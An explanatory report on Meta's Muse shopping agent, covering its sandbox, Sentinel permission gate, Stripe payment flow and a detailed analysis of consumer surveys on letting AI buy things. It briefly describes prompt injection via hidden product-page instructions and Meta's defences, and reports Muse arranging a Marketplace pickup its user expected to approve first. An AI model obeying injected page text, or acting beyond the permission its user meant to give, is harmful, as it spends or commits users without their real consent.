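# Whether consumers will let Meta's Muse spend their money

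## How Muse buys things for a user

Muse is a personal AI agent from Meta that can find a product online, fill in the checkout and pay. Meta launched it in the United States on 8 September 2026. Three days later, *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026), a Fortune article, reported that most consumers did not trust AI enough to let it spend their money. By 9 November, Muse had passed 11 million users in the United States and Canada, according to *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (Ingham, 2026). Whether these two facts conflict depends largely on how much of a purchase Muse handles and where the user steps in.

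An AI agent carries out tasks in apps and on websites for a person, rather than only answering questions. When an agent does some or all of a shopper's part, up to payment, people in the industry call it agentic commerce. Muse runs on Muse Spark, a model that Meta unveiled in April (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). At launch, the agent was available only in the United States, on iPhones, Android phones and the web. People could talk to it in its own app or in WhatsApp, and Meta promised in *Introducing Muse* that most of what people need would be free. Canadians were using it by late September, and Meta opened it to adults in the UK in November.

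Much of what Muse can do depends on what its user connects to it. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), a technical post by a Meta vice-president, describes ready-made links to email, cars, homes, Instagram and Facebook. Muse can also write its own link to any service that offers a programming interface. The user sets the access for each link and can, for example, let Muse read email but not send it.

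Muse can buy from shops that are not Meta partners. Meta named Currys, Marks & Spencer, Trainline and easyJet among its UK partners, but GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) points out that "partner" covers two arrangements. With some partners, a customer connects an account so that Muse can look up a booking or reorder something. With others, Muse uses the website much as a person would.

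### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a parent needs a child's raincoat before a school trip on Friday. The parent can tell Muse in a chat, in ordinary words, and then close the app. Muse also sometimes makes suggestions without being asked. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026) reproduces launch artwork in which Muse notes that Halloween is coming and offers to order costumes.

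Each user gets a virtual machine, which is a walled-off computer simulated in Meta's cloud. Muse searches in a browser there rather than on the parent's phone, so it can compare sizes and delivery dates for hours with the app closed. The parent can watch the browser as Muse works, take over the controls, or stop the task.

A web page can contain text that an AI system mistakes for an instruction from its user, an attack known as prompt injection. For example, a dishonest seller might hide an instruction on a product page for shopping agents to add an extended warranty. Sheasha writes that Meta designed the system assuming that Muse may be under attack from the data it reads. Muse therefore runs inside a sealed compartment of the virtual machine, while the services that hold passwords and enforce permissions run outside it. Other models check the main model's inputs and outputs, partly to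 catch injected instructions.

One of the services outside the compartment is Sentinel, a separate agent that controls Muse's access to the internet. According to Meta, nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval, and Muse cannot override it. Sentinel therefore checks Muse's actions during the search for the raincoat, before any money is involved. Muse proposes an action, and Sentinel allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user, as Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* explains. The user can limit a permission to a single task, service or transaction, or have it expire after a set time.

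Once Muse has a raincoat in the basket and a price, it shows the parent the purchase and waits for consent before paying. Stripe, the payments company that handles this part, says the user approves the total in the chat for every purchase. According to Meta, Sentinel runs separately from Muse at the system level and asks the user for permission when an action needs it. This separation is a sensible precaution, since the approval would be worthless if a hijacked agent could grant its own requests.

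Approving a total is still a fairly weak check. GeekRadar observes that the right price for the wrong shoe size looks plausible, and so does the right price for a raincoat that won't arrive until Saturday. The user also has to check the item, seller and delivery date, because this is the last chance to fix a mistake by editing the basket instead of returning a parcel.

Muse normally pays through Link, a digital wallet from Stripe with more than 300 million users. At the more than one million businesses that accept Link directly, Muse checks out with whatever payment method the user has saved. Elsewhere, Link issues a one-time-use card number, which keeps the real card details hidden. Stripe limits that number to the purchase the user approved, so a thief who copied it from the shop's records would have little use for it.

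Some launch coverage did not clearly distinguish the two routes. SiliconANGLE wrote that Link issues a single-use number for each purchase, and Meta mentioned only the card in its announcement. Stripe runs the system, so its narrower account is more reliable. Stripe says Muse never sees the underlying payment details on either route.

Link's wallet for agents is older than Muse. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* introduced it earlier in 2026 for any personal agent to use, with the user reviewing each spending request on the web or in Link's app. Meta has since added a second wallet, Shop Pay, which stores a shopper's payment and delivery details with Shopify, the company whose software runs many online shops. Meta promised support for Shop Pay at Muse's launch. On 1 October, Kitson (2026), in *Meta’s Muse will soon be able to complete purchases for users*, still described purchases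 at Shopify stores as imminent. By 24 November, GeekRadar listed Shop Pay as a working option.

Meta says Muse shows its user a complete audit trail of what it has done and what it plans to do, and in the UK version the log covers permissions as well as actions. After the purchase, the parent can check the steps Muse took to buy the raincoat. Link also covers some losses on eligible purchases.

Nearly all of this comes from Meta and Stripe, who have a product to sell. Constantin found the security design more considered than the usual launch-day assurances, but that judgement was based on a description. Meta does not claim that the design is completely secure. Sheasha says Muse will still make mistakes, and The Rundown AI's *Meta introduces Muse as personal AI agents face growing competition* notes that Meta admits prompt injection remains unsolved. On launch day, Meta also began offering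 the public up to $130,000 for a successful injection attack affecting one user.

Hiding the card number guards against theft of the card, but not against unwanted purchases. To avoid those, the user depends on the approval step and has to read what it shows. Meta's executives told Axios they knew that people who have to approve every small action may start approving by reflex, so Muse asks about more sensitive actions and goes ahead with lower-risk ones the user has already authorised. Shoppers will probably still read a request with a price on it if they see one a week, but they may not if they buy most things through Muse.

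### Four levels of delegation

Most shopping agents fit one of four levels of delegation, based on how much of a purchase the agent handles. At the lowest level, the agent only advises. For example, it compares three vacuum cleaners and recommends one, which the person then buys. At the second, the agent fills the cart, such as with the week's groceries, and leaves the checkout to the shopper. At the third, the agent pays after the shopper approves, as with the raincoat. At the highest, the agent pays without asking, for example by reordering cat food whenever the bag should be running low.

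Muse belongs at the third level, where it pays after the user approves. Users can also stay at a lower level by asking for a recommendation and buying the item themselves. The biggest step is from the third level to the fourth, because at the third level a person can still catch a mistake before any money is spent.

Meta still required users to approve Muse's purchases as of 24 November 2026. GeekRadar, drawing on Meta's UK announcement, reported that Muse must ask each time, even if the user has linked a shop account or stored a card. Stripe's wallet also required approval for each purchase at launch, though TokenFeed's *Stripe builds a wallet so your AI can shop without you* describes plans to let users set spending limits and conditions under which an agent may act without asking.

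It is less clear whether Muse needs a customer's approval before it pays at Walmart. On 23 November, KBY Technologies' *Walmart Meta Muse AI Shopping*, citing The Verge, reported that the American retailer now lets Muse buy with a profile of its own and a spending limit that the customer sets. The limit could be there because Muse pays without asking, or it could be a second safeguard on top of approval. Meta's statement about separate approvals accompanied the UK launch, so it does not settle the question for Walmart.

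Muse users can already give standing permission for some actions other than purchases. Matt Robb, a seller in Toronto, had allowed Muse to reply to messages on Facebook Marketplace, Meta's service for second-hand sales. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), Muse then arranged for a buyer to collect a keyboard while Robb was out. Robb had expected Muse to ask again before agreeing to a visit. No money was lost, but a similar misunderstanding could easily happen with purchases if a user's permission for one kind of action allows more than the user expected.

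### What people say and what they do

The survey result measures stated willingness, or what people say they would do, while the user count is one measure of observed behaviour, which includes recorded actions such as installing an app or completing a purchase. The two can differ for several reasons, even if nobody lies or changes their mind.

The simplest explanation is that the survey and Muse's user count may describe different people. A survey is meant to represent the public, whereas Muse's users chose Muse. The United States and Canada have roughly 300 million adults. If nine in ten refused ever to let an AI buy for them, that would still leave about 30 million people, nearly three times the 11 million who had used Muse by early November. Muse could therefore have that many users even if reluctance were very widespread.

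Survey answers and user counts may also measure different things. Someone asked about AI spending their money may well picture the fourth level, an agent that pays on its own, and say no. The same person could be content to have Muse find a raincoat and wait for their approval before buying it. People can also use Muse without buying anything, for example to sort their email or plan a dinner party. The number of completed purchases is therefore a much better measure of willingness to delegate a purchase than the number of users.

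Even when the person and the act are the same, a hypothetical question leaves out most of what people weigh in a real purchase, such as the particular raincoat, its price and the school trip on Friday. When the item is cheap, the trouble saved may outweigh a vague unease about AI. People can also start small and grow bolder if nothing goes wrong, which an answer given before they had tried an agent could not reflect. Surveys can also overstate use, because people can easily say an AI shopper sounds useful and then never connect a card.

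A payment record shows that someone approved a purchase, but not whether they trusted Muse, checked every detail because they didn't, or tapped the button out of habit. Repeat purchases would be more informative, especially from people who had already had something go wrong, and so would a willingness to move up a level when Meta or a shop offers it.

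## The survey behind Fortune's report

Fortune published Sataua's article on 11 September 2026 under a headline ending "most people don't want AI spending their money". Sataua argued that technology companies are keener to automate shopping than consumers are to give it up. People already use AI for parts of their shopping, and more of them now reach shops' websites through chatbots, but Sataua thought they may not want AI to do more than that. The evidence was a survey by Vogue Business, a fashion trade publication, which published the results as *You Cannot Trust a Machine*.

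Sataua gave the results below. The last column turns each share into a rough number of people, taking the sample as 250.

| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Would outsource their shopping to an agent, even one that knew their taste and past purchases | 31% | 78 |
| Trusted recommendations and summaries from AI chatbots | 24% | 60 |
| Would not share card details | 72% | 180 |
| Would not share browsing history | 46% | 115 |
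| Would not share location | 40% | 100 |
| Had never used AI to shop for fashion or beauty | over half | over 125 |
| Said AI consistently understood their personal style | 2% | 5 |

The 31% figure is for an imagined agent that already knew the shopper's taste. Fewer people would probably have accepted an agent that didn't. Only 24% trusted chatbots' recommendations, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 7% would hand their shopping to an agent even though they didn't trust a chatbot's advice. Some of them may have answered carelessly, but more likely they pictured something better than the chatbots they knew.

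However, more than half of respondents had never used AI for this kind of shopping, and almost none had found an AI that "consistently" understood their style, though that is a high bar. It makes little difference whether Vogue Business asked everyone about style or only people who had used AI, since five people would be 2% of the whole sample and perhaps 5% of the users. Respondents had to imagine an agent quite unlike anything they had tried, and some may have said no because they didn't believe it would work.

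Respondents seem to have worried more about their money than about their privacy. Far more people refused to share their card details than their location, and slightly under half refused to share their browsing history. This is mildly good news for Meta, because Sataua thinks the company's main advantage is what it already knows about people's interests from years of social media use.

### Who answered, and when

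The sample size, over 250 consumers, comes from Hogan Lovells' *Key takeaways from Vogue Business “The Future of AI” webinar*, the law firm's notes on an online event held on 7 May 2026. Vogue Business discussed the findings of its survey about AI in fashion and retail at the event, so it must have collected the answers at least four months before Meta launched Muse, and no respondent could have used Muse by then.

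Neither Sataua nor Hogan Lovells gives the survey's exact dates, the countries it covered, how Vogue Business found its respondents or how the questions were worded. Each of these could matter. For example, Muse launched only in the United States, so a sample of mostly Europeans would be weak evidence about its first customers.

The two accounts also differ in places, which makes the missing wording more of a problem. Sataua writes that more than half of respondents had never used AI to shop for fashion or beauty, while Hogan Lovells says they had never encountered it. Someone whose usual shop uses AI to decide which dresses to show first has encountered AI without choosing to use it, and may well not know. If Vogue Business asked about encounters, some respondents who said "never" were probably wrong.

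The accounts also differ on what people want from AI. According to Hogan Lovells, respondents who used AI in shopping cared mainly about discovering products, and less about finding deals or automating the work. Sataua thought most shoppers wanted to find deals or narrow their options, though that remark may not have been about this survey. In both accounts, people liked AI better as an assistant than as a buyer.

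Hogan Lovells attributes the reluctance to delegate to privacy concerns, arguing that people who guard sensitive information will not want to use agents, which often need it. This is plausible, but the percentages cannot establish it. Someone who enjoys shopping for clothes, for example, may not want an AI to do it, and would then see no point in giving it a card number even if privacy didn't concern them.

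### How far off the 31% could be

A survey of 250 people will rarely match the whole population exactly, even if the pollster picks them perfectly at random. Pollsters call the likely size of this chance error the margin of sampling error. They usually set it so that it covers the true figure in 95 surveys out of 100, according to AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from the American pollsters' professional association. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a share p gave a certain answer, the formula is:

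margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is 0.31 and n is 250. Multiplying 0.31 by 0.69 gives 0.2139, and dividing by 250 gives about 0.00086. The square root of that is the standard error, 0.029, or 2.9 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 5.7 points either way. With a random sample, the true share of people willing to outsource their shopping would probably lie between about 25% and 37%. Even 37% is well short of half, so the small sample is not much of an objection to Fortune's headline.

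But the calculation only works if the sample was random, and there is no sign that it was. AAPOR warns that the margin does not apply to opt-in surveys, in which people choose to take part, because nobody knows how likely each member of the public was to be included. If Vogue Business posted a link for its readers, or bought answers from a company that pays people who sign up to fill in questionnaires, the 5.7 points would not include the error from people choosing whether to take part, which is probably larger.

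If the public were evenly split on letting an agent shop for them, but people who dislike the idea were a little over twice as likely to fill in a survey about it, about 69% of the answers would come from people who dislike it. The survey would then find 31% willing, as Vogue Business did. Surveying 1,000 people in the same way instead of 250 would reduce the margin of sampling error to 2.9 points, but the survey would still find about 31% willing rather than 50%.

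Statisticians can combine the two kinds of error by adding their squares and taking the square root. If self-selection had shifted the result by 10 points, the typical total error would be the square root of 10² + 2.9², or about 10.4 points, nearly all of it due to self-selection. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, propose that pollsters base their published margins on the largest value this kind of total could have. They were writing about election polls, where the problem is that many people don't respond, but their reasoning also applies to self-selection.

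In a Pew Research Center test of nine opt-in panels, whose members select themselves, errors reached 15 points for some groups of people, according to *It's Time to Be Honest About the Limitations of Nonprobability Survey Panels* (Dutwin, 2025). Dutwin has a reason to stress the problem, having a rival panel to run that recruits by random sampling, but grants that opt-in panels often come close to the right answer for a country as a whole. If Vogue Business's 31% were 15 points too low, the correct figure would be 46%, still short of a majority. The error would have to exceed 19 points for the correct figure to be a majority.

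That is somewhat reassuring, although the comparison may make Vogue Business's survey look more reliable than it is. Companies that run large panels generally try to make their samples resemble the public, while a fashion publication that surveyed its own readers would get people who care a lot about clothes. Many of them presumably like shopping and would rather not leave it to an agent. They may also have been less used to AI than other shoppers. In SalesTechStar's *Athos Commerce Report Reveals AI, Fragmented Discovery, and Rising Consumer Expectations*, 60% of British consumers said they used AI tools at least occasionally when shopping for fashion, against fewer than half of Vogue Business's respondents. Athos sells software to online shops and asked a different question, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a more typical sample might have been keener on agents.

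Paid volunteers would bring a different problem, because some of them may be bots. Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, a talk to American pollsters, reported work by Zhang and colleagues that found signs of AI bots in 6% to 19.6% of responses across several online panels, and in 41% in one. At 6% to 19.6%, between 15 and 49 of 250 answers would have come from bots. Their effect on the result is hard to guess, since a bot's answers wouldn't reflect a real view of shopping agents. Pollsters also can't count on statistical adjustment to repair such samples, as Langer lists several studies in which it did not consistently make opt-in surveys more accurate.

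### From the survey to the headline

Fortune's headline may be true, but the 31% figure wouldn't be enough to establish it even if it were exactly right, because the other 69% may include people who were unsure. If Vogue Business let people answer "not sure" and more than 19% of respondents did, fewer than half would have refused.

A bigger difficulty is that "outsource" could mean any level of delegation, from filling the basket to paying without asking. The results contain a small clue that respondents did not all read it the same way. The 31% who would outsource and the 72% who would not share card details add up to 103%, so if both questions went to everyone, at least a few people gave both answers. They can hardly have taken "outsource" to mean giving an agent their card number and letting it pay.

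Muse has an approval step, which Sataua's article mentions, so it does not fit the most alarming reading. As far as anyone has reported, Vogue Business did not ask about an agent with such a step, and people may well have answered differently if it had. CXM (2026) reported in March that, in surveys by the delivery company Radial, 34% of respondents would let an agent act if they approved each step.

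The worry about card details applies more to Muse, but the way Muse pays partly addresses it. According to Stripe, its Link wallet never shows Muse the card details, and some shops get only a one-time-use card number. This should reassure people who fear that an AI might leak the number or type it into a fraudulent website, but it won't reassure those who don't want to store a card with yet another company, because they still have to trust Stripe with it. Vogue Business's 72% probably includes both groups, and nothing published about the survey separates them.

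Some respondents also feared that if buying became too automatic, they could lose control of their spending. Hiding the card does nothing about this. The approval step helps, but perhaps not very much, since a person can approve every purchase and still be dismayed by the bill at the end of the month. Typing in a card number and an address gives people time to change their minds, whereas with Muse they only have to agree to a total in a chat.

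Clothes are also an unusual thing to ask about, because whether a coat is right depends on how it fits and whether the owner feels like themselves in it, and an agent cannot easily check either. Far less can go wrong with a phone charger or a bag of cat litter. Sataua draws a similar line between asking AI for the cheapest television and letting it choose one. People who would never let an agent pick their clothes might happily let it buy washing powder, so a survey about fashion may overstate the reluctance Muse faces.

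Survey evidence on whether consumers trust AI recommendations is mixed. Mackey (2025), in *Nearly 60% Use AI to Shop*, cites surveys in which almost half of consumers trusted AI more than a friend on what to wear. Those surveys were conducted by Bloomreach, which sells AI software to retailers. In Vogue Business's survey, 24% trusted chatbot recommendations, and the difference is far too large for sampling error to explain.

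People seem to be cautious about letting AI buy dull goods too. Gartner (2026) surveyed 322 Americans in January and found that at most 11% would let AI make the purchase decision, even for things like household supplies. If taste were the main obstacle, that figure should have been well above Vogue Business's 31%. It was probably lower because Gartner asked specifically about letting AI decide, but a dislike of delegating clearly isn't confined to people who care about clothes.

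There is also little sign that Muse's arrival changed consumers' attitudes. Two weeks after the launch, *Consumers trust AI to advise, but don’t consent to it purchasing* (Vartabedian, 2026) reported much the same split in a survey by the payments company ACI Worldwide, though some or all of the respondents may have answered before Muse came out.

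## Other surveys and why their answers differ

In surveys published in 2026, the share of consumers who would let an AI buy for them ranged from 9% to 69%, and Vogue Business's figure was 31%. Few of the surveys measured the same thing, because the agents they described had different amounts of freedom and some surveys counted anyone who would delegate even one kind of purchase.

The highest figure comes from Croud (2026), a marketing agency that surveyed 2,000 Americans. Croud reported that 69% were open to AI buying for them without their approval "in at least one category". That qualification matters because no single category got more than 27%, but the headline of MediaPost's *Study* (2026) left it out.

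Croud lists ten categories, from groceries to insurance, and the shares of respondents who accepted each one add up to 241%. The average respondent therefore accepted 2.4 categories. All of those acceptances came from the 69%, who therefore accepted an average of about 3.5 of the ten.

The share of people who say yes at least once also tends to grow with the length of the list. Suppose 24% of people accepted each of ten categories. About 94% (1 − 0.76¹⁰) would accept at least one if their answers were unrelated across categories, but only 24% would if the same people accepted every category. Croud's 69% lies between the two, and a longer list could have pushed it higher.

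The survey used by Channel V Media, a New York public relations agency, has the same problem. Prosper Insights & Analytics ran it in June 2026 with 7,675 US adults. Rijo (2026) reports in *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* that 40% would hand an agent at least one everyday task, but no more than about 12% would hand over any single task. Booking a restaurant was the most common choice, followed by buying groceries at 11%.

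The same survey found that 8% of Americans use agents and 18% think they are a good idea, with another 41% unsure. At least 22% must therefore have been willing to delegate something to an agent without thinking agents are a good idea. These answers can be consistent, since someone can want an agent to book a table and still have doubts about agents in general.

PYMNTS got a high figure because it asked about interest, which commits people to very little. PYMNTS's *70% of Consumers Say Yes to AI Agents for Shopping* describes a survey of 2,299 US adults by its research arm, PYMNTS Intelligence (2026), between 10 November and 10 December 2025. About 70% were interested in using agents for things like travel planning and grocery shopping. Of those, 49% would let an agent complete both routine and larger purchases, or roughly 34% of everyone surveyed. In PYMNTS's *Everyday Planning and Shopping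 Lead Consumer Shift to AI Assistants*, only three in ten respondents were interested in an "autonomous" assistant for at least some of their everyday planning.

Survey questions that ask for a comparison can also mislead. *Talk to my AI agent* (Wright, Oteh and colleagues, 2026), a report from the consultancy Accenture, says that 74% of consumers would sooner rely on a personal AI agent than on their best friend to buy something for them. But people who would trust neither with their credit card can still prefer the agent. In the same survey, only 9% would let an agent shop and pay on its own.

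### Willingness at each level of delegation

Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026) has the best sample. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 4,073 US adults in September and October 2025. It recruits its panel from randomly selected households, so the sampling error margin of about two points is more meaningful than it would be for an opt-in survey.

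Consumer Reports asked how comfortable people would be with an agent buying routine products without getting their approval each time, "when it notices I'm running low or due for renewal". About 24% were comfortable, 64% were not, and the rest were unsure. The survey was about financial services, and its examples of agents involved trading shares and moving savings. That focus may have made people more cautious than a survey about shopping would have.

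The other samples vary more in quality:

- Accenture's is the largest, with 25,590 people in 16 countries. Chain Store Age's *Accenture* dates the online survey to 7–22 January 2026.
- Quad's *The New Rules of Retail Trust in the Age of AI* (2026) uses an online Harris Poll of 2,180 US adults from 5–7 February.
- YouGov asked 1,000 Americans five questions that it had worked out with a director at Visa, the card network.
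- Horizon Media (2026), an advertising agency, surveyed 1,000 US consumers in March. Its research group, Horizon Futures, calls them "AI-forward shoppers", so they don't represent the public.
- Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* covers adults in the US, the UK and Canada who use the internet.

Two further figures come from smaller reports. Russell's *Survey* covers one by Contentsquare, which sells analytics software. The other is by Accornero, founder of the company The AI Praxis, who surveyed Americans and Britons.

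The table groups the answers by level of delegation, with a separate group for questions that did not mention approval. It also includes the Gartner and Radial surveys. None of the surveys gives the share of people comfortable with the second level, filling the cart, though Forrester says some were.

| Level of delegation | Survey | What the agent would do | Willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises | Wright and colleagues for Accenture | Work with the shopper | 85% |
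| Advises | Horizon Media | Hunt for deals | 70% |
| Advises | Gartner | Narrow the choice of household supplies | 31% |
| Pays after approval | Croud | Buy in at least one category | 75% |
| Pays after approval | Croud | Buy in a given category | 31–41% |
| Pays after approval | Radial | Act, with approval of each step | 34% |
| Pays after approval | Wright and colleagues for Accenture | Choose, then wait for approval to pay | 32% |
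| Approval not mentioned | Wright and colleagues for Accenture | Follow a specific instruction, such as to reorder | 74% |
| Approval not mentioned | YouGov | Make purchases | 42% |
| Approval not mentioned | Quad | Make everyday purchases | 39% |
| Approval not mentioned | Quad | Buy larger items | 34% |
| Approval not mentioned | Horizon Media | Complete a purchase | 33% |
| Approval not mentioned | Russell on Contentsquare | Complete a purchase | 30% |
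| Approval not mentioned | Accornero | Shop for Americans | 30% |
| Approval not mentioned | Gartner | Make the purchase decision | up to 11% |
| Pays without asking | Croud | Buy in at least one category | 69% |
| Pays without asking | Croud | Buy in a given category | 21–27% |
| Pays without asking | Forrester | Pay within preset limits | about 25% at most |
| Pays without asking | Consumer Reports | Buy routine products | about 24% |
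| Pays without asking | Wright and colleagues for Accenture | Shop and pay autonomously | 9% |

Willingness falls as the agent gets more freedom. The best evidence comes from surveys that asked about several levels of freedom, because differences between samples can't explain the fall. Accenture's figures drop from 85% for working with an agent to 32% for approving its choice and 9% for full autonomy. Croud found more people willing with approval than without it in all ten categories, with averages of 36% and 24%. Its headline figures, 75% with approval and 69% without, differ less because they count anyone willing in at least one category.

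The two surveys differ on how much approval matters. Without it, support for an agent was nearly three-quarters lower in Accenture's survey, but only about a third lower in Croud's. Accenture's example of an autonomous agent took over a family's grocery shopping and planned the meals, which is much more to hand over than one kind of purchase.

Some of Croud's respondents may also not have understood the difference between the two versions, since more AI users completely rejected the safer one. 23% said they were uncomfortable at any price with a checkout that needed their approval, compared with 19% for an agent that didn't need it.

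Most results from questions that did not mention approval fall between 30% and 42%. Respondents presumably made their own assumptions about approval, as they may have done with Vogue Business's "outsource". There are two exceptions. In Accenture's survey, 74% would let an agent carry out specific instructions, while in Gartner's, 11% would let AI make the decision. The gap suggests that people also care about who chooses the product.

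Muse has almost nothing to decide when it reorders a particular detergent, but it has a lot to decide when it looks for a suitable raincoat. Both purchases stop at the same approval step, and a survey that only asks whether people would let an AI "buy" won't distinguish between them.

### How much the sample and sponsor matter

Croud matched its sample to the American population by age and gender, but its respondents seem unusually familiar with AI. Its July edition reported that 82% used AI, while Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about half of US adults used chatbots in February. The surveys asked different questions and AI use was growing, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

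To estimate this effect roughly, suppose AI users are twice as willing as other people to let an agent buy without approval. If 82% of a sample are users and 24% of the whole sample are willing, then about 26% of users and 13% of non-users are willing. In a population split evenly between users and non-users, about 20% would be willing. The same adjustment would lower Croud's 69% to about 57%. This correction is sizeable, but smaller than the effect of counting everyone who accepts at least one category.

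Horizon's results also suggest that who is surveyed affects the results less than what they are asked. Of its AI-forward shoppers, 56% used AI daily, yet only 33% were comfortable letting it complete a purchase. Quad's survey of the general public got 39% for everyday purchases and 34% for larger ones. Nationality seems to make a modest difference. Croud found 56% of Britons open to AI buying in at least one category, 13 points below its American figure. Accornero's British figure was 26%, only four points below its American one.

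Most of the sponsors have an interest in the answer. Croud and Channel V both help brands appear in AI systems' answers, so they benefit if brands believe shoppers will soon leave purchases to AI. Accenture advises companies on preparing for agents. Visa earns money when people pay by card. PYMNTS covers the payments industry, and it found that people most trusted banks, digital wallets and card networks to provide an agent.

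A sponsor can get a useful number without falsifying anything, either by choosing a favourable question or by asking several and putting the best answer in the headline. The second seems more common here. Accenture has plenty to gain from agents, yet it found the lowest willingness to let them pay without asking, although its report opens with the best-friend comparison. Croud's results for single categories, 21% to 27%, are close to the 24% found by Consumer Reports, which doesn't sell shopping agents. This makes the detailed figures more believable than the headlines.

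Some sponsors have a reason to prefer a low number. Horizon, which sells marketing, warned brands that they could lose the loyalty of 27% of their customers because of automated shopping. It got this figure by multiplying the 68% of respondents who thought an agent might not act in their interests by 40%, which it treated as the rate of bad experiences. The 40% was the share of respondents who expected to feel anxious or frustrated even after a successful purchase, so it doesn't measure how often purchases go wrong. Quad, a large commercial printer, reported in its survey on AI shopping that 64% of Americans felt better informed when they received printed catalogues.

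Independent pollsters have done little research on this question. Pew's main 2026 findings on AI cover chatbot use and general attitudes. Majorities think AI is advancing too fast and will put their personal information at risk. Neither Gallup nor AP-NORC appears to have published a poll on letting AI buy things. YouGov's survey addresses a similar question, but Visa's director helped design it.

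There also appears to be no poll since the launch about shopping with Muse or trusting Meta to do it. *Consumers want AI to help them shop* (Sandle, 2026) reported in late November that European consumers were comfortable with AI's advice but mostly not ready to give an agent control of their money. Adding Meta's name might not change the answers much, because Forrester found low trust whichever company provided the agent. But people have much stronger opinions about Meta than about an unnamed company, and a general question can't capture those.

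### Who is more willing

Younger people are somewhat more willing to let AI spend their money. In YouGov's survey, 48% of Gen Z and Millennials were likely to let AI make purchases for them, against 33% of Baby Boomers. Retail Dive described a survey in which 44% of Baby Boomers, compared with 35% of people overall, preferred to have a human review an agent's transactions before it bought anything.

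The age gap is wider for advice. Quad found that 60% of Millennials and 25% of Boomers would trust an agent over a shop assistant to recommend a product. But younger people were still reluctant to let an agent do the buying. Muse might therefore have many young users who value its advice but buy things themselves.

People with more AI experience also seem more willing to delegate. *Who Really Wants an AI Personal Assistant?* (Webster, 2026) reports PYMNTS data in which AI experience and "pressure" predict who is ready to hand over control first. Croud likewise found that people who would delegate at least three categories were unusually familiar with AI, but not significantly wealthier than the general population.

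People who already like AI are more likely to use it and would probably be more open to agents anyway, so this doesn't show that using AI makes people willing to delegate. Consumer Reports also found that the difference between users and non-users almost disappears when money is involved. For example, 47% of AI users and 25% of non-users would be very comfortable with AI giving them driving directions. For an algorithm that sets car insurance premiums using data from the car, the figures were 6% and 4%. Setting a premium is quite different from buying groceries, but the result is a reason not to assume that today's chatbot users will soon let agents pay.

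Even a payment method that people find useful can take a long time to spread. Forrester points out that it took more than a decade before one in four online American adults had used Apple Pay for a purchase in the previous three months.

Consumers' willingness to allow autonomous purchases varies only modestly by type of product. In Accenture's survey, it was highest for recurring services such as insurance and utilities, at 12.5%, and the lowest figure for any type of purchase was 7%. Croud's figures for buying without approval also cover a narrow range, from 21% for new insurance to 27% for subscriptions.

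In Croud's survey, people were almost as willing to let an agent buy cheap clothes as household essentials. Without approval, 23% would let an agent buy clothing under $50 and 26% would let it buy household essentials. With approval, the figures were 37% and 40%. So Vogue Business's focus on fashion may have lowered its result by only a few points, though Croud did not ask about expensive clothes, where a bad choice would matter more. Channel V's survey found a clearer difference between cheap and expensive purchases, where 11% would let an agent buy groceries and 5% would let it buy a car.

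Consumers' willingness to let an agent spend their money depends heavily on the amount. Of the 42% in YouGov's survey who were likely to use a shopping agent, 81% would not let it spend more than $100 without authorisation, and 48% would not let it spend more than $25. So about 22% of all respondents would allow more than $25, and 8% would allow more than $100. The first figure is close to the 24% whom Consumer Reports found comfortable with automatic routine purchases, and the second is close to Accenture's 9% for full autonomy. Much of the apparent disagreement between surveys may come from respondents imagining different sums.

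Men in YouGov's survey would also let an agent spend more. Among likely users, 25% of men and 12% of women would allow a purchase over $100, although the same share of men and women, 12%, said they were "very likely" to use an agent.

### Why people refuse

Forrester's respondents repeatedly raised four concerns: losing control, errors and who would pay for them, distrust of an agent's decisions, and data security and privacy. Errors were also a concern in Accornero's survey, where 39% said their biggest fear was that the agent would buy the wrong item.

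People have some reason to expect mistakes. Gartner surveyed 846 US consumers in November and December 2025. Of those who had used AI to help with a recent purchase, 54% said they had to check everything it told them, and 62% said the information wasted their time. Better models may have reduced these complaints since then. But if shoppers still feel they must check everything, an agent that buys the item saves them little effort. *AI shopping assistants growing in popularity, but consumer trust still lags* (Hanford-Ostmann and Liebergen, 2026) reported in July that most people still verified AI recommendations before buying, especially for costly or health-related purchases.

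Other consumers doubt that a shopping agent would act in their interest. Horizon found that 76% thought an agent should work for the shopper, while only 27% believed that agents do. In Quad's survey, 75% said they would trust an agent less if they learned that brands were paying to influence it. This could be a particular problem for Meta, which makes most of its money from advertising. An approval step does little to help, because a shopper who sees a reasonable raincoat at a reasonable price cannot tell whether Muse passed over a better one.

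Privacy is another common concern. Quad found that 73% of Americans were uneasy about how AI might use their shopping data, and 54% disliked the idea of giving an agent access to their shopping history. PYMNTS Intelligence says that people who don't use AI at all cite concern about personal information as a key reason. Chain Store Age reports that four in ten of Accenture's respondents wanted to stay involved in at least one part of shopping because they enjoyed it or felt attached to a brand.

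People seem to want a way to undo a purchase about as much as a chance to prevent it. PYMNTS's *Shoppers Trust Banks Over Retailers to Let AI Buy* argues that shoppers trust their own ability to supervise and reverse an automated purchase more than they trust the technology. When an agent lost their trust, Horizon's respondents most wanted a veto (54%) and easy returns (48%).

Consumer Reports asked what would make people more comfortable with agents making financial decisions for them, and allowed several answers. The most common was being able to reach a human who could override the agent (47%), followed by approving each action (45%), full reimbursement for mistakes (44%) and an easy way to undo what the agent had done (43%). A quarter of respondents said nothing would make them comfortable.

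## Experiments on delegating a purchase

Surveys can show that people dislike the idea of an agent spending their money, but they can't establish what would change people's minds. Experimenters can test this by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of the same task. They can also put AI agents in a mock shop and observe what the agents buy.

### Algorithm aversion

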